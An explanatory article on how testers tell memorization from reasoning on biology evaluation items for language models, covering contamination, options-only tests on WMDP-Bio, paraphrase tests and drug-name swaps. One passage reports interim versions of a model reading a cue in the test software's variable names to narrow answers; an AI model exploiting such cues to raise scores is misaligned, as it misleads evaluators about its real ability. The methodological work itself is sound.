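# Telling memorization from reasoning on biology evaluation questions

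## What a correct answer to a biology question can come from

A language model is a program that produces text after training on a very large body of existing text, much of it from the web. Developers and outside researchers test what a model can do in biology by giving it questions with known answers, which range from multiple-choice questions on molecular biology to laboratory protocols that contain a mistake. A question together with its answer or marking scheme is called an item, and the model's score is the share of items it gets right. People usually treat the score as a measure of ability, which is safe only if the model worked out its answers rather than recalling them. Often nobody can be sure that it did, because the training text may already contain the items or the papers they were based on.

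Contamination means that the training data contains a test item, its answer, or a close variant of either. Memorization is answering by recalling text seen in training, whether that text is the item itself or the paper or protocol it is based on. Reasoning is reaching an answer by combining knowledge with the details of the question, so that the answer changes when the relevant details change. Contamination alone does not establish that an answer was memorized, because a model trained on an item may still answer it by reasoning.

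A laboratory that wants help with failed experiments needs the scores to show whether a model will be right about an experiment that nobody has written up. AI companies use similar tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, compares the model with human experts on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and hands-on knowledge. Astra passed the expert threshold on three, and OpenAI therefore treats it as "High" in biological risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Astra scored 55.8% on one of the three, a set of 322 virology troubleshooting questions with a threshold of 31%.

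Automatically graded questions are only part of the evidence on biological risk. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, estimated that such questions make up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic relied mostly on hands-on testing by a small number of experts for a more recent decision. Ho and Berg also noted that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because a quiz leaves out much of real laboratory work. Memorization makes a high score even more ambiguous.

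### Five routes to one answer

In one invented item, a student uses PCR (polymerase chain reaction, a method for making many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA) to copy a 900-base stretch of a tomato gene. The product should appear on the gel as a bright band, but the gel shows only the size markers. A control reaction in the same run, copying a stretch of the same length from the same DNA, gives a strong band. The control differs only in its primers, the short pieces of DNA that attach to the two ends of the stretch and start the copying. The student's primers come loose from DNA at about 55 °C and the control's at 72 °C, and the student has set the attachment step to 68 °C. The question is why there is no product, and the options are that the copying enzyme has lost its activity, that the attachment step was too hot for these primers, that the gel stain failed, and that the copying step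 was too short.

The annealing step was too hot, and a model can work this out by reasoning. The control band shows that the enzyme works and that the extension step was long enough, and the visible size markers show that the stain worked. Only the primers differ between the two reactions, and 68 °C is above the melting temperature of the student's primers but below that of the control primers.

A model could also recall the item. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways items get into training data: developers scrape the test's files from the web; scrape blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss it; fine-tune the model on question-and-answer collections that include test-like material; or add the items on purpose to raise a score. Searching the training data for exact copies misses paraphrases and near-duplicates. Thapa, Wu and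 colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, found that several public training sets for medical reasoning models contained questions from the tests that researchers use to grade such models.

A model can also answer correctly by recalling the protocol behind an item, even if the item itself was not in its training data. Suppose the item's writer took a published protocol for this tomato gene, which gives 52 °C for the attachment step, and changed the temperature to 68 °C. A model that recalls the original temperature can answer correctly without using the control reaction, which was supposed to be the difficult part of the item.

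A shortcut is a cue that reveals the answer without requiring the knowledge being tested, such as a correct option that is longer than the wrong ones. Cues can also appear outside the options. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick out the true binders from five candidates without being told how many there were. Some interim versions of Astra inferred that there was exactly one because a variable in the test software had "single_true" in its name. This cue narrowed the possible answers but didn't identify the binder, and the released model scored 0%.

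Finally, a model with web access can look the answer up during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied systems that run many searches before they answer. On 100 questions from MedQA, a public set drawn from medical licensing exams, Gemini Deep Research opened pages showing both the question and its answer for 60. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, opened no such pages for the MedQA questions, but it did for 78% of questions in a different set, built from PubMed articles. On the 39 occasions when another agent, Tongyi Deep Research, came across a MedQA answer, its share of correct predictions rose from 8% just before to 90% just after. The 8% is somewhat too low because turns without a prediction counted as wrong.

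The effect on the total score can still be small. Gemini Deep Research scored 99% on those 100 questions with search and 97% without it, so it could evidently answer most of the 60 another way. Even the 97% is not a clean measure of reasoning, because MedQA questions have circulated online for a long time. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions.

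### Recalling a fact and recalling an item

A correct answer can come from remembering a general rule or from remembering the question itself. Biologists learn that primers attach well a few degrees below the temperature at which they come loose, and a model can legitimately learn this from textbooks too. The rule is also useful for diagnosing other failed PCRs. A model that has only stored "tomato gene, no band, too hot" can answer correctly about this student's PCR, but its answer is no evidence that it could diagnose another student's.

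It is harder to decide whether recall of a protocol should count towards the score. Such recall is useful to a scientist who follows the published protocol, but much less useful to one whose procedure is recorded only in the laboratory's own notebooks, so the decision depends on which scientist's needs the score is meant to reflect.

Memorization and reasoning are easier to tell apart in mathematics. A school problem needs few facts, and a tester can change the numbers to get a new problem whose answer follows entirely from the text. Written reasoning also helps far more there. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, had 15 open models answer a large general-knowledge test twice, once immediately and once after reasoning step by step. On average, the steps added 19.0 percentage points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but only 0.5 in biology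 and medicine. The models were fairly small by present standards, and the comparison misses any reasoning a model does without writing it down. Still, the one model with heavy training in step-by-step reasoning showed the same pattern, gaining 22.7 points in mathematics and 4.6 in biology and medicine. Yang and colleagues attribute the small gains in biology and medicine to missing facts, which thinking longer does not supply.

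Correct answers often come from memory because many biology questions ask for recall. Thapa and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the questions in 11 biomedical test sets and found that only 32.8% depended mainly on reasoning. The sorting is uncertain. A medical expert who independently labelled 100 questions agreed with the reference labels on 79, and a rule that used only question length reached 72% accuracy. Roughly two thirds of these questions were therefore meant to be answered from memory. For those, the tester has to work out whether a model remembers the fact or the test question itself, when either would produce the same quick, correct answer.

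A correct answer can also come from long practice on one type of question, which falls between memorization and reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a model that has seen either three school mathematics problems of a certain style or 10,000. The next problem is new to the model either way, but solving it may take real reasoning after three problems and little more than pattern completion after 10,000. Similarly, a model that has read thousands of "no band on the gel" questions may need little more than pattern completion to answer the one about the tomato gene.

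### Changing the words and changing the meaning

A correct answer alone doesn't show how it was produced, so testers change the question and see how the answer responds. A paraphrase test rewords the item while keeping its meaning and correct answer. For the PCR item, the tester might put the temperatures first, call the student a technician and describe the empty lane in other words. A perturbation test changes the item so that the correct answer changes. Suppose the student sets the attachment step to 50 °C, and the control lane is now empty as well. Heat no longer explains the failure, the size markers still show that the stain worked, and a normal copying time is enough for 900 bases, so the remaining explanation is the enzyme.

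A model that reasons should give the same answer when a question is reworded and a different answer when a decisive detail changes. A model that has memorized the question may fail when the familiar wording is gone, and it tends to repeat the old answer when a decisive detail changes but the wording is otherwise the same. The distinction is less clear when applied to all five routes to a correct answer.

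| Source of the answer | Reworded, same meaning | Details changed, new correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the item | May fail, unless distinctive names or numbers remain | Tends to give the old answer |
| Recall of the protocol behind it | Stays correct | Correct only if the protocol also covers the new case |
| Shortcut in the options | Stays correct while the options stay the same | Picks the same option, now wrong |
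| Looking it up | Stays correct if a search still finds the page | Tends to give the old answer |
| Reasoning | Stays correct | Gives the new answer |

Rewording a question mainly tests whether a model is recalling that specific item, so a correct answer to the reworded version is weak evidence of reasoning. It is considerably stronger evidence if the model correctly changes its answer when the question's meaning changes.

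Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tried both edits on school mathematics problems. They picked problems that a model could solve in at least one of ten attempts with no written working, because a model that does this may be recalling the answer. After they changed one number, the models' answers still matched the old solution for about 30% of the problems. When the models were allowed written working, this fell to between 16% and 25% for the English problems. About one in ten edits accidentally left the correct answer unchanged, so 30% is an upper limit on recall.

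Liu and colleagues selected problems that the model had already solved. After rewording, the three models solved 70% to 86% of the English problems without written working and nearly all of them with it. Part of the drop is probably due to chance rather than the rewording, because some of the original successes were lucky and would not have been repeated if the model had been given the unchanged problem again.

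Experiments that control what a model has seen show most clearly how far memorization can survive rewording. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks with four options each. A private list determined which option was correct, and the answer could not be worked out from the task itself. Singh then trained two versions of each model on opposite halves of the list, so that for every task one version had seen the answer and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrases. When Singh also renamed the tables and data fields, the gain was still 2.8 to 5.6 points. Each task carried a unique code that stayed the same throughout, which gave the models a fixed cue for recalling the answer. An unusual gene name or strain number could provide a similar cue in a reworded biology question.

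### False positives and false negatives

Any contamination test can produce false positives, where it indicates contamination that isn't there, and false negatives, where it misses real contamination. If the new wording of the PCR item leaves it unclear which primers belong to the control, a model that has never seen the item will do worse on it, and the drop will look like lost recall. This would be a false positive. A false negative can occur when the model still recalls a memorized answer after the question is reworded, because the tomato gene's name triggers it.

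Few tests have measured error rates, because few testers know what the training data contained. Tests that use search logs are an exception, since people can read the pages an agent opened. Wang and colleagues compared their automatic detector of leaked answers with human labels. On one medical set, it found 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. On MedQA, about 5% of its alarms were false.

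It also matters whether a positive result is meant to show that a model saw an item or how much this changed its score, two questions that Singh separates. Gemini Deep Research, with its 60 leaked answers, would be a true positive for exposure but nearly a negative for effect on the score.

Which error is worse depends on how the evaluation is used. For a laboratory choosing an assistant, it is a false negative, because the assistant will perform worse than expected. In a judgment of biological risk, a false positive may be worse, because it can lead people to dismiss a real and dangerous ability as mere recall.

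### From a gap in scores to a share of recalled items

Many tests compare a public set of items with a fresh one that the model cannot have seen. A simple formula turns the gap between the two scores into an estimate of memorization. Let m be the share of public items that the model recalls, and suppose that it gets all of these right. It solves the remaining items at some rate r. Then

score = m + (1 − m)r

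The model has nothing to recall on fresh items, so m is zero and the score is r. Suppose a model scores 80% on the public set and 65% on the fresh one. Then 0.80 = m + (1 − m) × 0.65, which gives m = 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43.

A gap of 15 points implies recall of 43% of the items because the model would have solved most of the recalled items anyway. In a public set of 200 items, 43% is about 86. The model would have solved 65% of those, or 56, without recall. Recall made the difference only for the other 30, which are 15% of the set and account for the 15-point gap.

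The estimate is subject to sampling error. With 200 items in each set, the standard error of the gap is the square root of (0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or 4.4 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 9 points. The true gap could plausibly be between 6 and 24 points, and m between about 0.2 and 0.6. The model very probably recalls something, but how much is very uncertain. Biology sets are often smaller than this. One of the four tests behind OpenAI's "High" rating has 60 questions, and with 60 items in each set the margin would be about 16 points, which is larger than the gap itself. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 600 items in each set.

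These margins cover only chance error. The formula also assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, and adding items does not help if that assumption is wrong. If the fresh items are actually 5 points harder, the model would have solved 70% of the public items without any recall, and m falls to 0.33. If they are 15 points harder, m is zero and the difference in difficulty explains the whole gap. Fresh items may well be harder, because their writers often intend them to be.

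The formula also assumes perfect recall. If the model gets only 90% of its half-remembered items right, the same two scores give an m of 0.60. In Singh's experiment, the models had seen the answer to every task on the exposed side many times, yet they chose correctly in only 28% to 36% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. The formula would put m between 4% and 14%, although exposure was 100%. These rates will not carry over to biology sets, because Singh's training setup does not imitate ordinary contamination from the web, but they show that an estimate of m does not measure how many items a model has seen.

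The formula's remaining assumption is that the items contain no shortcuts. If the public items have telltale options and the fresh ones do not, the gap grows and m rises for a reason unrelated to memory. If both sets have them to the same degree, r rises and the gap narrows, because recall makes the difference on fewer items, while m stays the same. The 65% in the example is therefore the rate at which the model answers unseen items correctly by any means, including lucky guesses and recalled protocols, and its rate of correct reasoning may be much lower.

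## Hiding the question: the WMDP-Bio options-only test

An options-only test shows a model the answer options for each item without the question. With four options, a model that is only guessing will be right about 25% of the time. A clearly higher score means that the options contain clues to the correct answer or that the model has seen the item before. The test needs no new questions, so it takes little effort to run. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran it on WMDP-Bio, a public biology test, in *Deep Ignorance*.

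Li, Pan and colleagues released WMDP-Bio in March 2024 in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with similar tests on cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The biology questions are multiple-choice with four options and cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, with the sensitive parts taken out. Researchers use them to estimate what a model knows and to check whether a method for removing that knowledge has worked. Like Ho and Berg, Li and colleagues treat a low score as more informative than a high one. The first release had 1,520 biology questions. In April 2024 the maintainers dropped some that had too little potential for misuse, according to project notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, and the current version has 1,273.

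O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether a model stays ignorant of this material if its developer removes the relevant documents before training. Cues in the options would spoil the measurement because they could let an ignorant model score well. The cues in WMDP-Bio are strong enough that always picking the longest option scores 46%.

### Three models without the question

O'Brien and colleagues gave three open models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 31.81% of the set. O'Brien and colleagues classed these as shortcut questions and named the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust.

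If the three models had been guessing, each would have had a one-in-four chance on each question, and all three would have been right on one question in 64, or about 20 in total. They did much better than guessing, so a fairer comparison uses their actual scores. If their successes were independent, all three would have been right on 0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 = 14.1% of the questions, or about 179.

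The actual figure, 405, is more than twice that, so the models tend to succeed on the same questions. At the other extreme, suppose that some questions give their answer away to every model and the models guess on the rest. An average score of 52% would require 36% of the questions to be giveaways, and all three models would be right on about 472. The actual figure is much closer to 472 than to 179.

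The models must therefore share something, which could be sensitivity to the same cues, knowledge of the same biology or memory of the same text. A common preference for one letter could add to the overlap. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports that on an exam for Ukrainian judges, the small model Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92% of items and scored 29.2% without the question, mainly because A was correct slightly more often than the other letters. Such a preference can raise a score by a few points, but it could produce a score of 50% only if about half the correct answers had the same letter.

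Removing the 405 questions left little for these three models to exploit. Subtracting 405 from each model's correct answers gives blind scores of 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% on the remaining 868.

### Shortcuts or contamination

WMDP-Bio is public, so a model trained after March 2024 may have seen the items with their answers and may recognise an item from its options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore included Llama 3.3, whose stated training cutoff is December 2023, three months before WMDP was released. A question counted as a shortcut only if all three models answered it correctly, so Llama 3.3 answered all 405 shortcut questions correctly. If the cutoff is accurate, it cannot have done this by remembering the items. It also had the highest blind score of the three, so there is no sign that the other two gained from contamination, although the models differ in other ways.

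The argument depends on Meta's stated cutoff, which outsiders cannot verify. Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024) page gives the model's release date as December 6, 2024, nine months after WMDP came out. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry notes that Meta has not documented the main training data or the data for later fine-tuning.

Even an exact training cutoff could rule out only that a model had seen the items themselves. Li and colleagues describe a collection of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, that includes the papers the question writers worked from. Many of those papers will have been available to a model whose training data ended in December 2023. Such a model could recognise the correct option as a finding from a paper it had read, and recognise none of the other three. It would then have memorized the source without having seen the item,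 and an options-only test cannot distinguish this from using a cue in the wording.

Searching the source texts could narrow this down. Ovcharov looked for the opening words of every exam option in 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation. The search found the correct option word for word in 58% of items, but also 44% of the wrong options. A search program that answered only when exactly one option turned up would have scored 12.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 38.3% without seeing the questions, so exact quotation explained little of its success. A tester could run the same search over the papers behind WMDP-Bio, though it would miss any option that restates a paper's finding in new words.

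### When a blind answer uses biology

In an invented item, the question is why baker's yeast keeps producing gas in the middle of a ball of dough, where the oxygen has run out. The options are that yeast makes its own oxygen from light, that yeast can break down sugar without oxygen, that yeast cells have no nucleus and so need no oxygen, and that yeast takes its energy from salt. Only the second is true of yeast. Someone who knows this can pick it without seeing the question, and the answer is evidence of some biological knowledge.

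In the tomato gene item, by contrast, knowledge of PCR does not single out one option when the question is hidden, because enzymes do lose activity, stains do fail, and attachment steps are sometimes too hot. An options-only test would class the yeast item as a shortcut and the tomato item as sound. The yeast question does add little, but it would be wrong to conclude that the yeast item measures no biology.

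The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained can be used to check how far this applies to WMDP-Bio. They all have 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One was trained on unfiltered data, and others on data that had passed through a strong or a weak filter. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list related to the topics of WMDP-Bio, about 8% of documents in the main training phase. The weak filter was the same in that phase, but in the final phase it put back documents that a second program classified as harmless. The table gives the scores of these models and of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model of similar size, when the questions are shown.

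| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% |

O'Brien and colleagues take the unfiltered model's 30-point gap between the two groups as confirmation that the test contains exploitable patterns. But the gap would also appear if the 405 questions were easier even without such patterns. Questions that three models can answer from the options alone probably concern better-known biology than the rest.

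The filtered models are more informative. The strong filter lowered the score by 24.2 points on the shortcut questions and by 8.5 on the Robust ones, while the weak filter lowered it by 16.5 and 9.3 points. These drops suggest that the shortcut questions test more than the ability to spot a long option or an odd one out, since removing biology documents should do little harm to that ability. Lack of practice with the format is an unlikely cause, because extra training on multiple-choice questions raised the Robust scores of the unfiltered and weak-filter models by only about 2 points each.

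The larger drops on the shortcut questions do not mean that those questions measure biology better. The unfiltered model had further to fall on them, since it scored 48 points above chance there and only 18 points above chance on the Robust questions. The strong filter removed about half of that margin in both groups, while the weak filter removed 34% of it on the shortcut questions and 51% on the Robust questions. The weak filter's drop was 7.2 points larger on the shortcut questions, but the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points at 95% confidence, so it could be sampling noise. The strong filter's printed scores also contain a small error, because its two subset scores average to 39.3% rather than 39.91%.

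Still, much of the models' knowledge relevant to these 405 questions came from biology documents. It is unclear whether that knowledge was general understanding or recall of particular papers, because the filters removed the sources of both. The filtered models still scored 49% and 57% on the shortcut questions, which may have come from surface cues or from basic biology that the filters did not remove. They did not fully use the cues, since the longest-option rule scores higher than both models on the whole test.

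Dropping the shortcut questions also changes how effective the filters look. The strong filter appears to remove 12.9 points of knowledge on the full test but only 8.5 on the Robust subset. The choice of subset matters less for comparing models. When O'Brien and colleagues left out the shortcut questions, all seven unfiltered models they scored, including their own, lost between 8 and 10 points, and the ranking didn't change.

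The reasoning that models write when they see only the answer options also suggests a mixture of cues and knowledge. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three general tests and sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning on school science questions by strategy. The models sometimes relied on shallow cues, such as one number looking less round than the others, but more often they recalled facts about the options, discarded false ones or worked out what the question probably was. When a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if its answer was correct, but only 9% of the time if its answer was wrong. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer, and the team could not rule out that some of the questions had appeared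 in the models' training data.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used the last of these strategies to define shortcuts more strictly. Their tool flags an item only if models answer it correctly from the options alone and infer a question that differs from the real one. The best automatic judge for comparing the two questions agreed with human labels 82% of the time. Applied to the 405 questions, this rule would not flag those that the models had in effect reconstructed. It could still flag the yeast item, because a model might use its knowledge of biology to choose the only true statement but guess that the question was "Which of these is true of yeast?"

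A model's success without the question also does not show how it answers when it can read the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested 12 models on 820 commonsense questions designed to detect reliance on the answer options. They found no sign of such reliance when the question was present. The result is old and does not concern biology, but it is a reason not to subtract the blind score from the ordinary score and treat the remainder as knowledge.

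### Scoring each answer without a list

O'Brien and colleagues also built a cloze version of WMDP-Bio, which never lists the options. The tester gives the model the question followed by one candidate answer and records the probability the model assigns to the words of that answer. The tester repeats this for all four candidates and counts the most probable as the model's choice.

Each answer's score is the logarithm of its probability divided by its length. Comparing total probabilities would put longer answers at a disadvantage, because every additional word multiplies the total by a number below one. For example, a four-word answer with a log probability of −12 averages −3 per word, while a ten-word answer with a log probability of −20 averages −2. The ten-word answer therefore scores higher, even though its total probability is lower.

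Of the 1,273 questions, 197 could not be converted. Some had options such as "all of the above" or "both A and C", which mean nothing on their own. Others asked which of the listed items was the most effective or the best description, so the answer depended on the other items. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to identify these questions, which left 1,076.

The unfiltered model scored 36.34% on the cloze version, and both filtered models scored at about chance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 72.43% on the full multiple-choice test to 46.28%. Only part of such a fall can be attributed to shortcuts, because the cloze version is a harder task and a model may know the answer but expect different wording, which would be a false negative. The ranking of the seven models changed this time, with Tulu-3 8B, for example, overtaking Llama.

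The format prevents a model from picking the longest option or the odd one out, because the options appear separately. It protects less against the kind of cue in the yeast item. The statement that yeast can break down sugar without oxygen may be more probable than the three false ones whatever question comes before it. A tester could check for this by scoring the four answers without the question.

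Another experiment suggests that test-taking skill still raises scores on the Robust subset. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 separate questions to adjust the filtered models' internal activity so that the models would answer correctly. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on the cloze version. They tentatively suggest that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

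### Other tests and stronger models

Published options-only results for other laboratory biology tests are scarce, and the nearest comparisons come from medicine and general science. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports a baseline that never reads the question and picks whichever option was most often correct in the training set. It scored 28.09% on 3,842 medical questions, against 25.04% by chance. This rule is much cruder than a language model reading the options, so its low score does not rule out shortcuts in the questions. The paper also pairs each question with the options from a different question, a control that would suit biology tests well. A model that relies on the question should then fall to chance.

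Asking a model to guess without the question can also understate the cues in the answer options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to find the correct option without the question. On MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test where chance is about 10%, it scored 41%, compared with 23% for the same model without that training. They also examined GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of a commonsense test that other researchers had produced partly to make the answers harder to guess without the question. After training, the model scored 93% on the cleaned subset and 87% on the original test.

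The Robust subset of WMDP-Bio could have the same weakness, since only three models were used to filter it. Ovcharov tested for this weakness in law. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each of 11,990 exam items eight times without the question, with the options in a different random order each time, and Ovcharov removed the items it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 items that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%, while GPT-5.6, which had not been used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. Most of the other models scored close to chance, so the problem was limited to a few of the strongest.

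It is uncertain how far this carries over to biology, but many WMDP-Bio options, like those in the law exam, are complete statements that can be true or false on their own. In a second law test, where the options were mostly pointers such as "i and iii", Ovcharov found no success when the question was hidden. The original filter for the Robust subset relied on models much weaker than current frontier models, so anyone who uses the subset for a frontier model should repeat the options-only test with that model.

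Rewriting the wrong options can save an item from being discarded. In the yeast example, the three false statements could become true ones that do not answer the question: yeast divides by budding, its cells have a nucleus, and it grows faster at 30 °C than at 10 °C. A model would then have to know why the dough keeps rising, or at least guess what the question was about. The rewritten items also need a blind test. When Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in the law exam, blind accuracy fell to 16.8%, well below chance, because the new wrong options were more attractive than the correct one. A model that learned to avoid attractive options could exploit that.

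## Rewording the question: paraphrase tests and drug-name swaps

A paraphrase test, unlike an options-only test, gives the model all the information it needs to work out the answer. A second language model can do the rewriting, so the test takes little effort, but the result is hard to interpret because new wording can change a score for reasons unrelated to memory.

### An exam in three wordings

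*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports a paraphrase test on 100 questions from MMLU, a large public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The questions covered six subjects, and about 17 were on high-school biology. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each question. The paraphrased version asked the same thing in entirely different words. The indirect version described key things instead of naming them, so a question about mitochondria might refer to "the structures that make most of a cell's ATP". Six models answered the original questions and both new versions.

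Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. In biology it fell from 79.2% on the originals to 70.8% on the indirect versions. The paper gives no separate biology score for the paraphrases.

The biology figures match 76 and 68 correct answers out of 96, the total for six models answering 16 questions each, so the drop is eight answers. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the drop would be the square root of (0.792 × 0.208 / 96 + 0.708 × 0.292 / 96), or 6.2 points, and the 95% margin would be about 12 points. The true change could plausibly range from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 4.

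This margin is only a rough guide. Each model answered the same questions in both versions, which makes the comparison more precise than one between two separate sets. But six models answering the same 16 questions provide less information than 96 independent answers, because one confusing rewrite can mislead all six models and could account for six of the eight lost answers. If the models always succeeded and failed together, there would in effect be only 16 answers per version, and the margin would be about 30 points. The paper reports only totals, not the results for each question that would show which effect is larger.

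Even a bigger sample would not show that memorization caused the drop. To answer an indirect question, a model must first work out what the description refers to, and this extra step can cause errors in a model that has never seen the original question.

### When rewording raises a score

GPT-4o's overall score rose from 58.8% on the original questions to 67.7% on the paraphrases. Removing familiar wording can stop a model from recalling a memorized answer, but it should not help the model find the right one, so the rise suggests another cause, such as clearer wording or luck. GPT-4o also wrote the paraphrases, perhaps in a form that suited it. Such factors could also lower another model's score by about 9 points, so DeepSeek-V3's 10-point fall on the same test is weak evidence of memorization.

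This rise, however, may be a clerical error. The subject scores are all consistent with 96 answers per subject, which implies 96 questions in total, and nearly all the models' scores are multiples of 1/96. The exceptions are the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the original questions, which equal 10/17 and 9/17. The paper also gives two different averages for the original questions, 61.5% across models and 66.0% across subjects, although both should describe the same answers. The two averages agree for the indirect versions.

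If the subject scores are right, the two GPT models must have averaged about 69% on the original questions. GPT-4o would then have scored slightly lower on the paraphrases, if it did at least as well as GPT-4o mini. The average loss from paraphrasing would be 9.6 points instead of 5.1.

DeepSeek-R1's score also rose, from 29.2% to 33.3%, a difference of four answers. Scores this close to chance are surprising for a strong reasoning model and suggest that the test software failed to read many of its answers. The paper instead attributes the low score to an unusual kind of memorization.

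### Brand names for generic names

Replacing a drug's generic name with a brand name, such as ibuprofen with Advil, changes a question much less than a full paraphrase does. The pharmacology stays the same, and a physician can check the result quickly. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) used such swaps to build a test called RABBITS, described in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*.

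They selected 525 generic drug names, each paired with one brand name, from RxNorm, a drug-name database run by the US National Library of Medicine. Software then swapped the names in MedQA and in MedMCQA, another public set of medical exam questions. Two physicians removed questions in which a swap had caused an error, such as the brand name of a skin cream replacing the name of an injected drug. This left 378 MedQA questions and 348 from MedMCQA. The original questions rarely used brand names, so the team reported results only for swaps from generic to brand.

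Across 23 models, accuracy fell by about 4 points on average. The table shows five of them, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | MedMCQA, original | MedMCQA, brand names | MedQA, original | MedQA, brand names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2% | 66.7% | 75.1% | 72.8% |
| Phi-3 medium | 72.4% | 60.3% | 58.5% | 53.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.5% | 79.9% | 85.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 86.5% | 90.2% | 88.4% |
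| Gemini 1 Pro | 68.1% | 73.9% | 70.6% | 73.0% |

With 348 questions, the margin of error on Llama's MedMCQA drop is under 7 points, so its 11.5-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 2.4-point drop on MedQA is well within the margin.

Gallifant and colleagues also used a separate multiple-choice test to check whether the models knew the brand names. The larger models matched brand and generic names correctly more than 97% of the time. The team concluded that the original scores may come from memorization rather than reasoning.

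The matching test does not fully rule out unfamiliar names as a cause of the lower scores. The MedMCQA questions contained 626 swaps, or 1.8 per question. A model that fails to recognise 3% of brand names would find at least one unknown name in about 5% of the questions. That could account for much of GPT-4o's 4-point drop, though not for Llama's. Models are also trained on far fewer examples of brand names. In Dolma, an open training collection of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the median generic name appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times.

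The team then searched Dolma for eight-word sequences from the test questions and found matches for 99.2% of the MedQA questions and 34.1% of the MedMCQA questions. If recall of the original wording explained the drops, accuracy should have fallen more on MedQA, but for most models it fell more on MedMCQA.

Gallifant and colleagues suggest that contamination explains this too, presumably because a model that has thoroughly memorized a question can still answer it after the swap. They point to OLMo 1.7 7B, which was trained only on Dolma and lost 3 points on MedMCQA and none on MedQA. But its MedQA score was only 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%, so it can't have been recalling many answers. An eight-word match is also weak evidence that the training data contains the question itself, because medical case descriptions share many stock phrases. A simpler explanation for the difference between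 the two sets may be that MedQA questions tend to be long cases with symptoms that help even if the drug name is unfamiliar, while a short MedMCQA question can depend entirely on the name.

Models with extra medical training provide better evidence of memorization. Llama 3 8B scored 60% on the original questions and 53% with brand names. Two versions fine-tuned by other developers, which ranked near the top of a public medical leaderboard, scored 80% and 85% on the originals but 66% and 70% with brand names. Their scores fell about twice as much as Llama 3 8B's, which suggests that some of their improvement depended on the original wording. About two thirds of the improvement remained after the swap, but this part could reflect either real medical knowledge or memorized answers that the models could still recall when the drug name changed.

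### Cues inside a drug's name

Generic names also contain information that most brand names lack. The World Health Organization standardises their endings by drug class, so a doctor can guess that an unfamiliar drug ending in "-cillin" is an antibiotic. Replacing amoxicillin with the brand name Amoxil removes that clue.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, measured how much models rely on these endings. They invented drug names such as "dimicillin" and asked ten models to choose a definition for each. The invented names made the models more likely to choose the definition that fitted the ending, even though "non-existent drug" was one of the options.

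The team then took 653 real drugs and replaced the beginning of the name, the ending or both with meaningless syllables. For each version, it recorded the probability the model gave the correct definition. Suppose this is 0.90 for the real name, 0.70 when only the real ending remains and 0.20 when neither part does. The ending alone then raises the probability by 0.50, which is 71% of the 0.70 increase from the full name.

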